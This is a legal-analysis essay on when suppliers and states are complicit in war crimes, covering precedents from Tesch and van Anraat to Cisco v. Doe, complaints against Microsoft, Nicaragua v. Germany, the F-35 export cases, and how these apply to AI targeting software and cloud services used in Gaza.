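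There was direct evidence against Tesch, though he denied it all. A former bookkeeper testified to reading a travel report in which Tesch proposed killing people with prussic acid, the gas's active ingredient, and offered to train SS men to do it. A stenographer recalled Tesch saying in 1942 that the gas was killing people.

The prosecution had no similar evidence against Weinbacher, so it relied on his position. He ran the firm for some 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, and had access to all its books. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and by early 1944 was taking nearly two tons of gas a month. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the murders would not have shown up in the orders, but the court still convicted him.

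The court acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had stressed that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, no amount of knowledge could make him guilty.

Weinbacher's conviction counts against an executive who argues that nobody told them. But the court gave no written reasons, and the judge advocate thought the real strength of the case lay in "what kind of a man Dr. Tesch was". A modern court would probably want firmer proof.

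### Frans van Anraat

A much better-reasoned precedent concerns Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010) reproduces the Dutch appeal court's main conclusions. Van Anraat delivered more than 1,100 tons between 1985 and early 1988, when Iraq had no other supplier. Iraq's military used mustard gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. One attack, on the town of Halabja in March 1988, killed thousands of civilians.

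Prosecutors did not need a verdict against the people who ordered the attacks. Iraq hanged Saddam Hussein for another crime before he could be tried for the attack on Halabja.

Van Anraat's contribution was easy to prove. The appeal court found that Iraq's use of the gas depended "to a decisive extent if not totally" on his shipments. Dutch law requires only that the help promoted the crime or made it easier, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The trial judge also rejected the excuse that the attacks would have happened anyway, as Dawn reported in *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*.

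On the war crimes charge, the court found that van Anraat knew Iraq was turning the chemical into mustard gas, was fighting a long war, and had already used such gas. It concluded that he therefore knew Iraq would use the gas again in the ordinary course of events. This reasoning did not require him to know which towns Iraq would attack.

The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009. According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), the court treated his continuing role as sole supplier after Halabja as a sign that he acted intentionally. That is weak evidence on its own, because the appeal court dated his last deliveries to early 1988 or that spring, so few can have come after Halabja. His knowledge of earlier gas attacks is better evidence of intent.

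Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The trial court acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because, according to the International Crimes Database, nobody had proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurds. The appeal court did not decide whether an accomplice must know of the killers' genocidal intent or need only knowingly accept a reasonable chance of it, as Dutch law provides. The evidence did not meet even the lower standard, so the same shipments could make him an accomplice to war crimes but not to genocide.

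The appeal court also found that van Anraat acted only for money and had no sympathy with the regime's aims. This did not help him in the Dutch court, and his sentence was increased from 15 to 17 years (the Supreme Court later took off six months because the case had taken so long). Under Article 25(3)(c), the same finding might have been his best defence.

Both cases were simpler than one about targeting software would be. Gassing prisoners and attacking a town with mustard gas are always crimes, so a seller who knew his product was being used that way knew of a crime. Targeting software can be used for lawful strikes, so a supplier who knows only that an army uses it does not yet know of any crime.

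### One company, three kinds of involvement

Suppose a court has already found that an air strike was a war crime. Officers bombed a family home to kill a man whom a computer model had ranked as a likely militant. They knew that nobody had checked whether he was a fighter and that a dozen civilians would die. A company could have been involved in this strike in several ways.

At the lowest level of involvement, the company sold the military email and spreadsheets. The claimant's best argument is that officers used them to circulate the target list, that the company had seen years of reports about violations, and that, legally, its help need only have made the crime easier. The company would respond that this was neutral commerce, since it sells the same product on the same terms to schools and hospitals, and that a rule making it an accomplice would also apply to anyone who sells the army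 bread.

Tesch's trial shows that legitimate uses are not a complete defence, since Zyklon B had them too. But the court was satisfied that Tesch knew about the murders, which is far more than knowing that an army has a bad reputation. A spreadsheet also has little effect on the strike. The company should win under every test.

Now suppose the company stores intercepted phone calls from an entire population. Newspapers report that officers search the recordings to choose targets and that some of the resulting strikes were unlawful, and the company then renews the contract. The claimant can show when the company knew. An executive who keeps a large, specially built account open after such reports resembles van Anraat, who kept supplying after other suppliers had pulled out.

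The company's best reply is that it could not see how the customer used its service. It cannot read the recordings and has good privacy reasons not to, it heard of the alleged use only from the press, and officers may be searching the same archive for hostages. This reply is persuasive for the period before the reports but much less so for the renewal. Many legal systems treat people as knowing the truth if they suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that cannot open a customer's files can still question the customer and its own staff, and can decline to renew if the answers are poor. The company can more convincingly demand proof that the recordings helped to select this particular target. Without that proof, the claimant's case about the strike is weak, even if the case about surveillance is strong.

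The outcome depends mostly on which court hears the case. A Dutch court, applying the "reasonable chance" standard, might convict the executive who renewed the contract. Under customary law, even good press reports may not be enough to establish knowledge. Under Article 25(3)(c), the executive would probably be acquitted unless an email or meeting minutes showed that the executive wanted to help with the unlawful strikes themselves.

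At the highest level, the company's engineers work alongside the intelligence unit and tune the ranking model. If the unit asks for more names and the engineers lower the threshold to supply them, it would be hard to deny that they contributed to the bombing of a house when the man inside was on the list only because of that change. The claimant can also use the engineers' own test results to prove that they knew about the errors. If they add 1,000 names at an error rate of 10 percent, they know that about 100 of those names are wrong.

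The company would answer that its engineers knew the model's error rate but did not know of a crime, because they could not tell which 100 names were wrong and expected officers to check every name. Tuning also usually makes a model more accurate, which protects civilians. This answer is good if the engineers believed that analysts examined the intelligence behind each name, but it mostly fails if they knew that officers approved names in 20 seconds without checking. Their knowledge could then satisfy customary law and, if the officers shared a criminal plan, Article 25(3)(d) as well.

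The engineers could not rely on Drosihn's acquittal, because they controlled the setting that put the man on the list. Their chief executive might face less legal risk than they do if nobody told headquarters what the engineers were doing.

### Cisco v. Doe

The United States used to be the obvious place to bring civil claims. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over claims by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law, and victims of abuses abroad regularly used it from 1980. On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended nearly all such claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026).

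Members of the Falun Gong religious movement sued the network equipment maker Cisco in 2011. They alleged that its engineers in California designed and kept improving a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to find, arrest and torture them, and that Cisco marketed the system in China as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong. If the allegations are true, Cisco's conduct was much closer to tuning an AI model for a military than to selling it office software. The case never reached trial, so no court tested the allegations.

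By six votes to three, the justices ruled that courts may not create new rights to sue under the statute for violations of international law. This also rules out new rights to sue for aiding and abetting those violations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that creating such rights is up to Congress and that these cases interfere with foreign policy. By eight to one, the court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture, does not cover people who only help.

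The ruling concerns who may sue in American courts and does not clear suppliers of complicity. Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises aiding and abetting. In practice, though, the ruling takes a lot of pressure off suppliers. The majority noted that few claimants had won such cases at trial but many had obtained large settlements.

People from Gaza have few remaining claims under these two laws. The Alien Tort Statute may still cover piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors, three wrongs recognised in 1789, but none of these resembles an air strike. The 1991 act also covers unlawful killings, but it applies to people who carry out or order the abuse, not to those who supply the perpetrator.

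Congress could pass a new law, and claimants could turn to other countries' courts. Claimants could also try ordinary state-law claims such as wrongful death, which the ruling did not address. A federal appeals court dismissed such claims in 2007, in a suit against Caterpillar by the families of people killed or injured when Israeli forces demolished homes with the company's bulldozers. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, and the judges did not want to second-guess its foreign policy. A cloud contract might avoid that objection if Israel paid for it with its own money.

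### Warnings and complaints against Microsoft

Most of the recent legal pressure on technology suppliers has fallen on Microsoft. On 7 December 2026, the evening before its annual meeting, a coalition including the Abolitionist Law Center, Tech Justice Law and the European Legal Support Center sent the company and its executives a second warning letter, a year after the first. According to Tech Justice Law's summary of the letter, *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups allege that there is a "reasonable and credible basis to conclude" that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. They want Microsoft to publish its full findings on Unit 8200, commission an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts, and end any business that may be contributing to violations.

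At least part of this concerns targeting. The coalition, citing press investigations, says in its statement that cloud and AI tools, including Microsoft's, helped Israel store data on nearly all Palestinians and quickly draw up lists of "kill targets". It does not link any Microsoft product to a particular strike.

A warning letter does not start legal proceedings, but it can serve as evidence later. Executives who have received two such letters cannot plausibly deny having heard the allegations, though they can still say they did not believe them. A court would then have to consider how good the evidence in the letters was and what the company did to check it.

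On the same day, the campaign group Ekō and the Dutch organisation The Rights Forum filed a complaint with the Dutch Data Protection Authority about Al-Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to travel for work, medical care or family visits. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that permit holders have to prove their return to the West Bank with a selfie and their GPS location. Amnesty International examined material from a Microsoft whistleblower and confirmed that important functions of the app run on the company's Dutch cloud services.

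The complaint is about surveillance and freedom of movement, not the choice of bombing targets. The groups also say the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they present this as a risk they have not proved, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). Microsoft told the news agency Anadolu that it takes the allegations seriously and will answer any questions from the regulator. It added that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud.

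That reply is weaker here than in a war crimes case. EU privacy law applies to a company that processes personal data through its European operations, wherever the people concerned live. A regulator does not have to find a crime or a criminal purpose. Microsoft can argue that it only processes the data on its customer's instructions, which would narrow its duties without removing them. Fines for some violations can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, as i24NEWS notes in *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). That would be around $11 billion, based on Microsoft's 2025 revenue of about $282 billion.

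The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had filed a similar complaint in Ireland in December 2025 about the Israeli military's surveillance data on Microsoft's European servers. That data is more closely related to targeting than the permit app is. Ireland's regulator said at the time that it was assessing the complaint.

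## When a supplying state can be held responsible

A government can be involved in another country's air strikes in three ways. It can supply technology or intelligence itself, such as when a spy agency passes on somebody's location. It can license a company's export. Or it can fail to regulate a company that needs no export licence, as is often the case with ordinary cloud services.

Microsoft's conduct does not automatically count as the conduct of the United States in any of these cases. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts treat many of the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials, bodies that exercise public authority on its behalf, and anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control.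 Registering a company, taxing it or licensing its exports is not control of this kind. A Microsoft employee who manages a project for Unit 8200 therefore acts for Microsoft, unless American officials are directing the project.

The state is still responsible for its own decisions about the company. These can include a decision to do nothing, because the International Law Commission treats an omission as a wrongful act if the state had a duty to act.

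### Knowingly helping another state

Article 16, which Nolte and Aust quote in full in a study of states that assist their allies, covers aid or assistance to another state's wrongful act. The helping state is responsible if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helping state committed it. A significant contribution is enough, even if it was not essential, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which summarises the commission's commentary. The wrongful act does not have to be a crime, so a strike that broke the laws of war only through carelessness could count. This removes one obstacle that prosecutors of executives face.

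Lawyers disagree about whether an assisting state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act or only know about it. The article mentions only knowledge, but the commentary also requires intent. Those who think intent is necessary rely on the commentary and on how governments behave. Allies constantly trade, train together and share intelligence, and some of them sometimes break the law. If knowing that were enough to make a state responsible, few governments could safely cooperate with an army at war, even to find hostages.

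Supporters of the broad reading reply that states help their allies to gain influence, money or a stable alliance, and almost never because they want violations committed, so a test of purpose would excuse nearly all of them. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), drafted by scholars rather than governments, go further and accept that it is enough if a state "knew or should have known". Moynihan (2016), writing for the think tank Chatham House, calls the required degree of knowledge or intent a "difficult issue". A middle position treats a state as intending any result it is practically certain its help will cause.

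Suppose a government sends surveillance data to an ally, and its own analysts report that the ally's officers approve each target in 20 seconds without examining the evidence. If the government keeps sending the data, it can be practically certain that some of it will contribute to unlawful strikes. It is then responsible on the middle view, even if it wishes the officers were more careful, but not on the narrow view. Under a "should have known" test, detailed newspaper reports might be enough to make it responsible. The middle view seems the most workable, since it protects ordinary cooperation without excusing a government that continues after learning the facts.

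### Duties that begin with a risk

Article 16 does not apply well to a government that merely does not restrain a company, because inaction is not usually a form of aid. Other rules require governments to act before anyone has proved a violation.

The best defined of these duties is the duty to prevent genocide. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered Serbia's role in the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. It held that the duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, and must do more if it has more influence over the likely perpetrators. A state that fails to do this is responsible even if it shows that its efforts would not have worked. The court found that Serbia had breached this duty but had not been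 complicit, because the evidence did not prove that Serbia knew, when it supplied aid, that genocide was about to take place.

For the United States, which has far more influence over Israel than any other supplier, reasonable means of prevention could include restricting cloud and AI services. But a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs, and no court has yet ruled on whether it occurred in Gaza.

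Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions applies to violations well short of genocide. It requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions "in all circumstances". On the narrow reading, which the United States favours, a government must make its own forces and population comply, but has no legal duty to police other armies. Its supporters say that most negotiators intended this in 1949, and that a duty to control everybody else's wars would be impossible to perform. On the broad reading, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defends, states must not assist violations and must also do what they reasonably can to stop them. Its supporters reply that a state can meet this duty by making a reasonable effort, even if the violations continue. The International Court of Justice has agreed with them that the article applies to states outside the conflict,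 but it has not settled how much those states must do.

The Arms Trade Treaty is more specific but covers less technology. It forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and it requires a risk assessment before other exports. It covers eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks to rifles, plus their ammunition and the parts needed to assemble them. The software controlling a fighter jet is arguably such a part, and the treaty encourages governments to apply it as widely as possible. But Lavender is not part of a jet or a bomb, and the treaty does not list cloud storage. The United States, where most of the big providers are based, never ratified the treaty.

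National rules can go further. The Dutch government told parliament that it refuses export licences for any type of strategic goods if there is a clear risk that they could contribute to violations of the laws of war. EU controls also cover some software, including software sent electronically. But these controls fit the Unit 8200 recordings poorly, because Israel's military sent its own data into a Dutch data centre and rented space there. The controls have gaps even for physical goods. In another letter, the government said that goods with both civilian and military uses can generally pass through the EU without a licence or notification, so it could not say which countries were sending them to Israel through the Netherlands.

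### Nicaragua v. Germany

The leading case against a supplying state concerns weapons. Nicaragua sued Germany, Israel's second-largest arms supplier, at the International Court of Justice on 1 March 2024 and asked for emergency measures. The court refused them by 15 votes to one on 30 April. However, ICTJ's *ICJ Rejects Emergency Measures Over German Arms Exports to Israel* (2024) notes that the court did not grant Germany's request to throw out the case.

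The order depended heavily on the facts of that spring. By Germany's figures, the monthly value of its licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. The judges did not rule that the exports were lawful, and they reminded all states of their duties under Common Article 1 and their obligations when they transfer arms to a country at war.

Germany suspended weapons exports to Israel for a few months in 2025 and then resumed them, according to *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case* (van den Berg, 2026). At hearings in September 2026, Germany argued that Nicaragua had not taken the proper steps before suing and that much of the claim fell outside the Genocide Convention. *Nicaragua tells top UN court Germany is violating international law* (Quell, 2026) reports that Nicaragua's lawyer replied that Germany's close ties with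 Israel meant it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide. The lawyer's reply nearly repeats the wording of the 2007 judgment.

The *Monetary Gold* principle, which Longobardo (2026) discusses in *Symposium on Jurisdiction, Responsibility, and Temporality*, is a harder problem for Nicaragua. Under this principle, named after a 1954 case, the court will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of a state that is not a party to the case. Israel is not a party, and Germany cannot have assisted an Israeli violation unless Israel committed one. Claims about risk are easier to decide without ruling on whether Israel broke the law, but those under Common Article 1 do not arise under the Genocide Convention.

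Van den Berg and Quell both wrote that a ruling on jurisdiction should come later in 2026. But the court takes about six months on average, according to The Standard's *Germany seeks to quash Gaza genocide case at top UN court*, and that would put the ruling in March 2027. A final judgment would take years more, and the court will probably not hear South Africa's genocide case against Israel in full until late 2029.

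Nicaragua could not easily have sued the United States in the same way, because the United States accepts the court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention only if it consents to the particular case. Germany has also become harder to sue. In October 2025 it responded to Nicaragua's case by adopting more restrictive terms for accepting the court's jurisdiction, according to *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026).

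### The 2024 opinion on the occupation

In its July 2024 opinion, on which Albanese relies, the International Court of Justice also found that other states must not help maintain Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory, and must take steps to prevent trade and investment that help maintain it. The second duty matters for technology because it can require a government to restrain private companies.

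The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2024 is more useful against the surveillance of the West Bank than against Lavender, because the judges expressly left aside Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the attack of 7 October. The opinion therefore supports a stronger case against a government that allows a company to host Israel's permit app for Palestinians than against one that allows a company to store data used only for air strikes in Gaza. The opinion is final but not binding. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly demanded that Israel end its presence in the occupied Palestinian territory within 12 months, but Israel did not do so.

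### The F-35 cases

British and Dutch courts have heard cases about parts for the F-35, a fighter jet that Israel has used over Gaza. In September 2024 Britain suspended export licences for items that might be used in the war. The government had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, according to the American Society of International Law. But it exempted F-35 parts that it could not identify as going to Israel, since partner countries draw on a shared supply. It justified the exemption by saying that stopping the parts could have "extraordinarily serious impacts" on security, Middle East Eye reports.

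The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq challenged the exemption. The High Court rejected the challenge in June 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025), which normally ends a case in the English courts. GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* points out that the judges held only that the question was not one for a court, so they did not decide whether the exports were lawful.

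In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered a halt to exports of F-35 parts to Israel because it saw a clear risk of serious violations. The Supreme Court overturned that decision on 3 October 2025, ruling that the minister, not the court, must assess the risk. According to the court's *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), a minister need not reopen an existing licence when circumstances change, but one who does must apply the clear-risk test and stop the exports if they fail it.

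Dutch ministers kept the ban because the ceasefire of October 2025 was too recent for a firm conclusion, according to the government's letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025). *Crucial victory*, a statement by PAX, one of the groups that sued, presents this as an admission that a clear risk remained, but the letter does not say that. Ministers kept the ban again in mid-May 2026 and promised another review within six months, according to the government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026). The ban covers only direct exports to Israel, so Dutch parts can still go to other countries in the F-35 programme.

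### From jet parts to cloud services

None of these courts found a supplying state complicit. The cases still matter for AI, because Article 16, the duty to prevent genocide and Common Article 1 apply to any kind of help. A government that itself provided a targeting model could not argue in its defence that software is not a weapon.

The licensing rulings apply less well to cloud services. The Dutch claimants could challenge an export licence for jet parts, which have an obvious military use. Somebody who objects to a cloud contract may find no licence to challenge, and the same servers may hold payroll records, hostage intelligence and lists of targets. A court would therefore need better evidence of how the military uses the service than it needed for jet parts.

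In one respect, though, a government has less excuse for not acting when the export is a cloud service. A jet part can't be recalled once it has shipped, but a provider supplies storage continuously and can cut it off, as Microsoft did in September 2025, so a government that learns of misuse midway through a contract can still act. Conditions on use may also be more practical for a cloud service. The Dutch government told parliament that the appeal court had left room for a licence during a wider regional war if Israel agreed not to use the F-35 in Gaza. For a cloud service, a regulator could require separate accounts for particular units and independent audits, although neither would reveal everything a customer does with its data.

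### Becoming a party to the war

A state can help another break the law without becoming a party to its war, and joining a war can be lawful. Once a state becomes a party, or belligerent, its forces must follow the laws of war in that conflict, and the other side may lawfully attack its soldiers and military sites there.

The ICRC has proposed a "support-based approach" for deciding when a state joins an existing war against an armed group. It has four conditions:

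1. An armed conflict is already under way.
2. The supporting state takes action related to the fighting in that conflict.
3. Its action supports one of the parties.
4. It acts on an official decision to support that party.

The support must also directly affect the other side's ability to fight. Refuelling bombers in the air, helping to plan an attack and providing intelligence for immediate use qualify. Money, training and general supplies of weapons usually do not, because they strengthen an army without forming part of a particular operation.

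Critics object that few states have endorsed the approach and worry that it makes wars spread. Normally a conflict with an armed group exists only once the violence between the two sides is intense, but under this approach a state could become a party without using force itself. It is also unclear whether support such as a continuous data feed counts as direct or indirect. The ICRC's best answer is that it would be odd for the officer who supplies the coordinates to keep a civilian's protection while the pilot who uses them loses it. The approach is reasonable for such close cooperation, but it is not settled law.

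A government that sends Israel's military a man's location half an hour before a bomb hits the house he is in is more likely to be a party to the conflict than one that allows a company to sell the military cloud storage. The second government is almost certainly not a party, even if officers searched the stored data to find the house, because the company is not part of the state and permission to trade is not a decision to take part in an operation. It could still breach Common Article 1 on the broad reading if it knew about repeated violations and did nothing.

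Under the ICRC's approach, the government that sent the location is probably a party to the conflict. But it has not assisted a wrongful act if the man was a fighter and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. If the strike was unlawful, the government's responsibility under Article 16 depends on what it knew when it sent the location.

### American and British intelligence over Gaza

The United States has acknowledged helping Israel with intelligence. In November 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was flying unarmed drones over Gaza to support the search for hostages. The Washington Post reported in June 2024 that Israel could use American intelligence only to find hostages and top Hamas leaders, not to target ordinary fighters.

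If Israel kept to that limit, American intelligence was not used in strikes on the junior operatives Lavender had marked. But the limit allowed help with finding senior commanders, and Abraham's sources said the military tolerated the most civilian deaths in strikes on them. The limit is therefore less reassuring about American responsibility than it sounds. Passing on a commander's current location for a strike is also close to the ICRC's own example of direct support, which bears on whether the United States became a party to the conflict.

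Britain has stated a tighter limit on the intelligence it shares. When its defence ministry announced surveillance flights over Gaza in December 2023, it said that the aircraft were unarmed, that their only task was to locate hostages, and that it would pass on only information relevant to rescuing them. This makes complicity much harder to argue, because rescuing hostages is a lawful aim. It does less to show that Britain is not a party to the conflict, because a rescue can be a major military operation. In June 2024 Israeli forces freed four hostages at Nuseirat in a raid that killed at least 274 Palestinians, according to Gaza's Health Ministry. The White House said afterwards that it had been helping Israel for months to locate hostages.

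There is no public proof that a location supplied by either government led to a particular unlawful strike. The case against the United States is the stronger of the two, partly because of what its officials seem to have known. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they had cut off a live drone feed over Gaza for at least a few days in the second half of 2024 because they were concerned about how Israel was conducting the war. That suggests they took the legal risk seriously, and it would make it hard for the United States to argue that it was unaware of the risk once the feed resumed.
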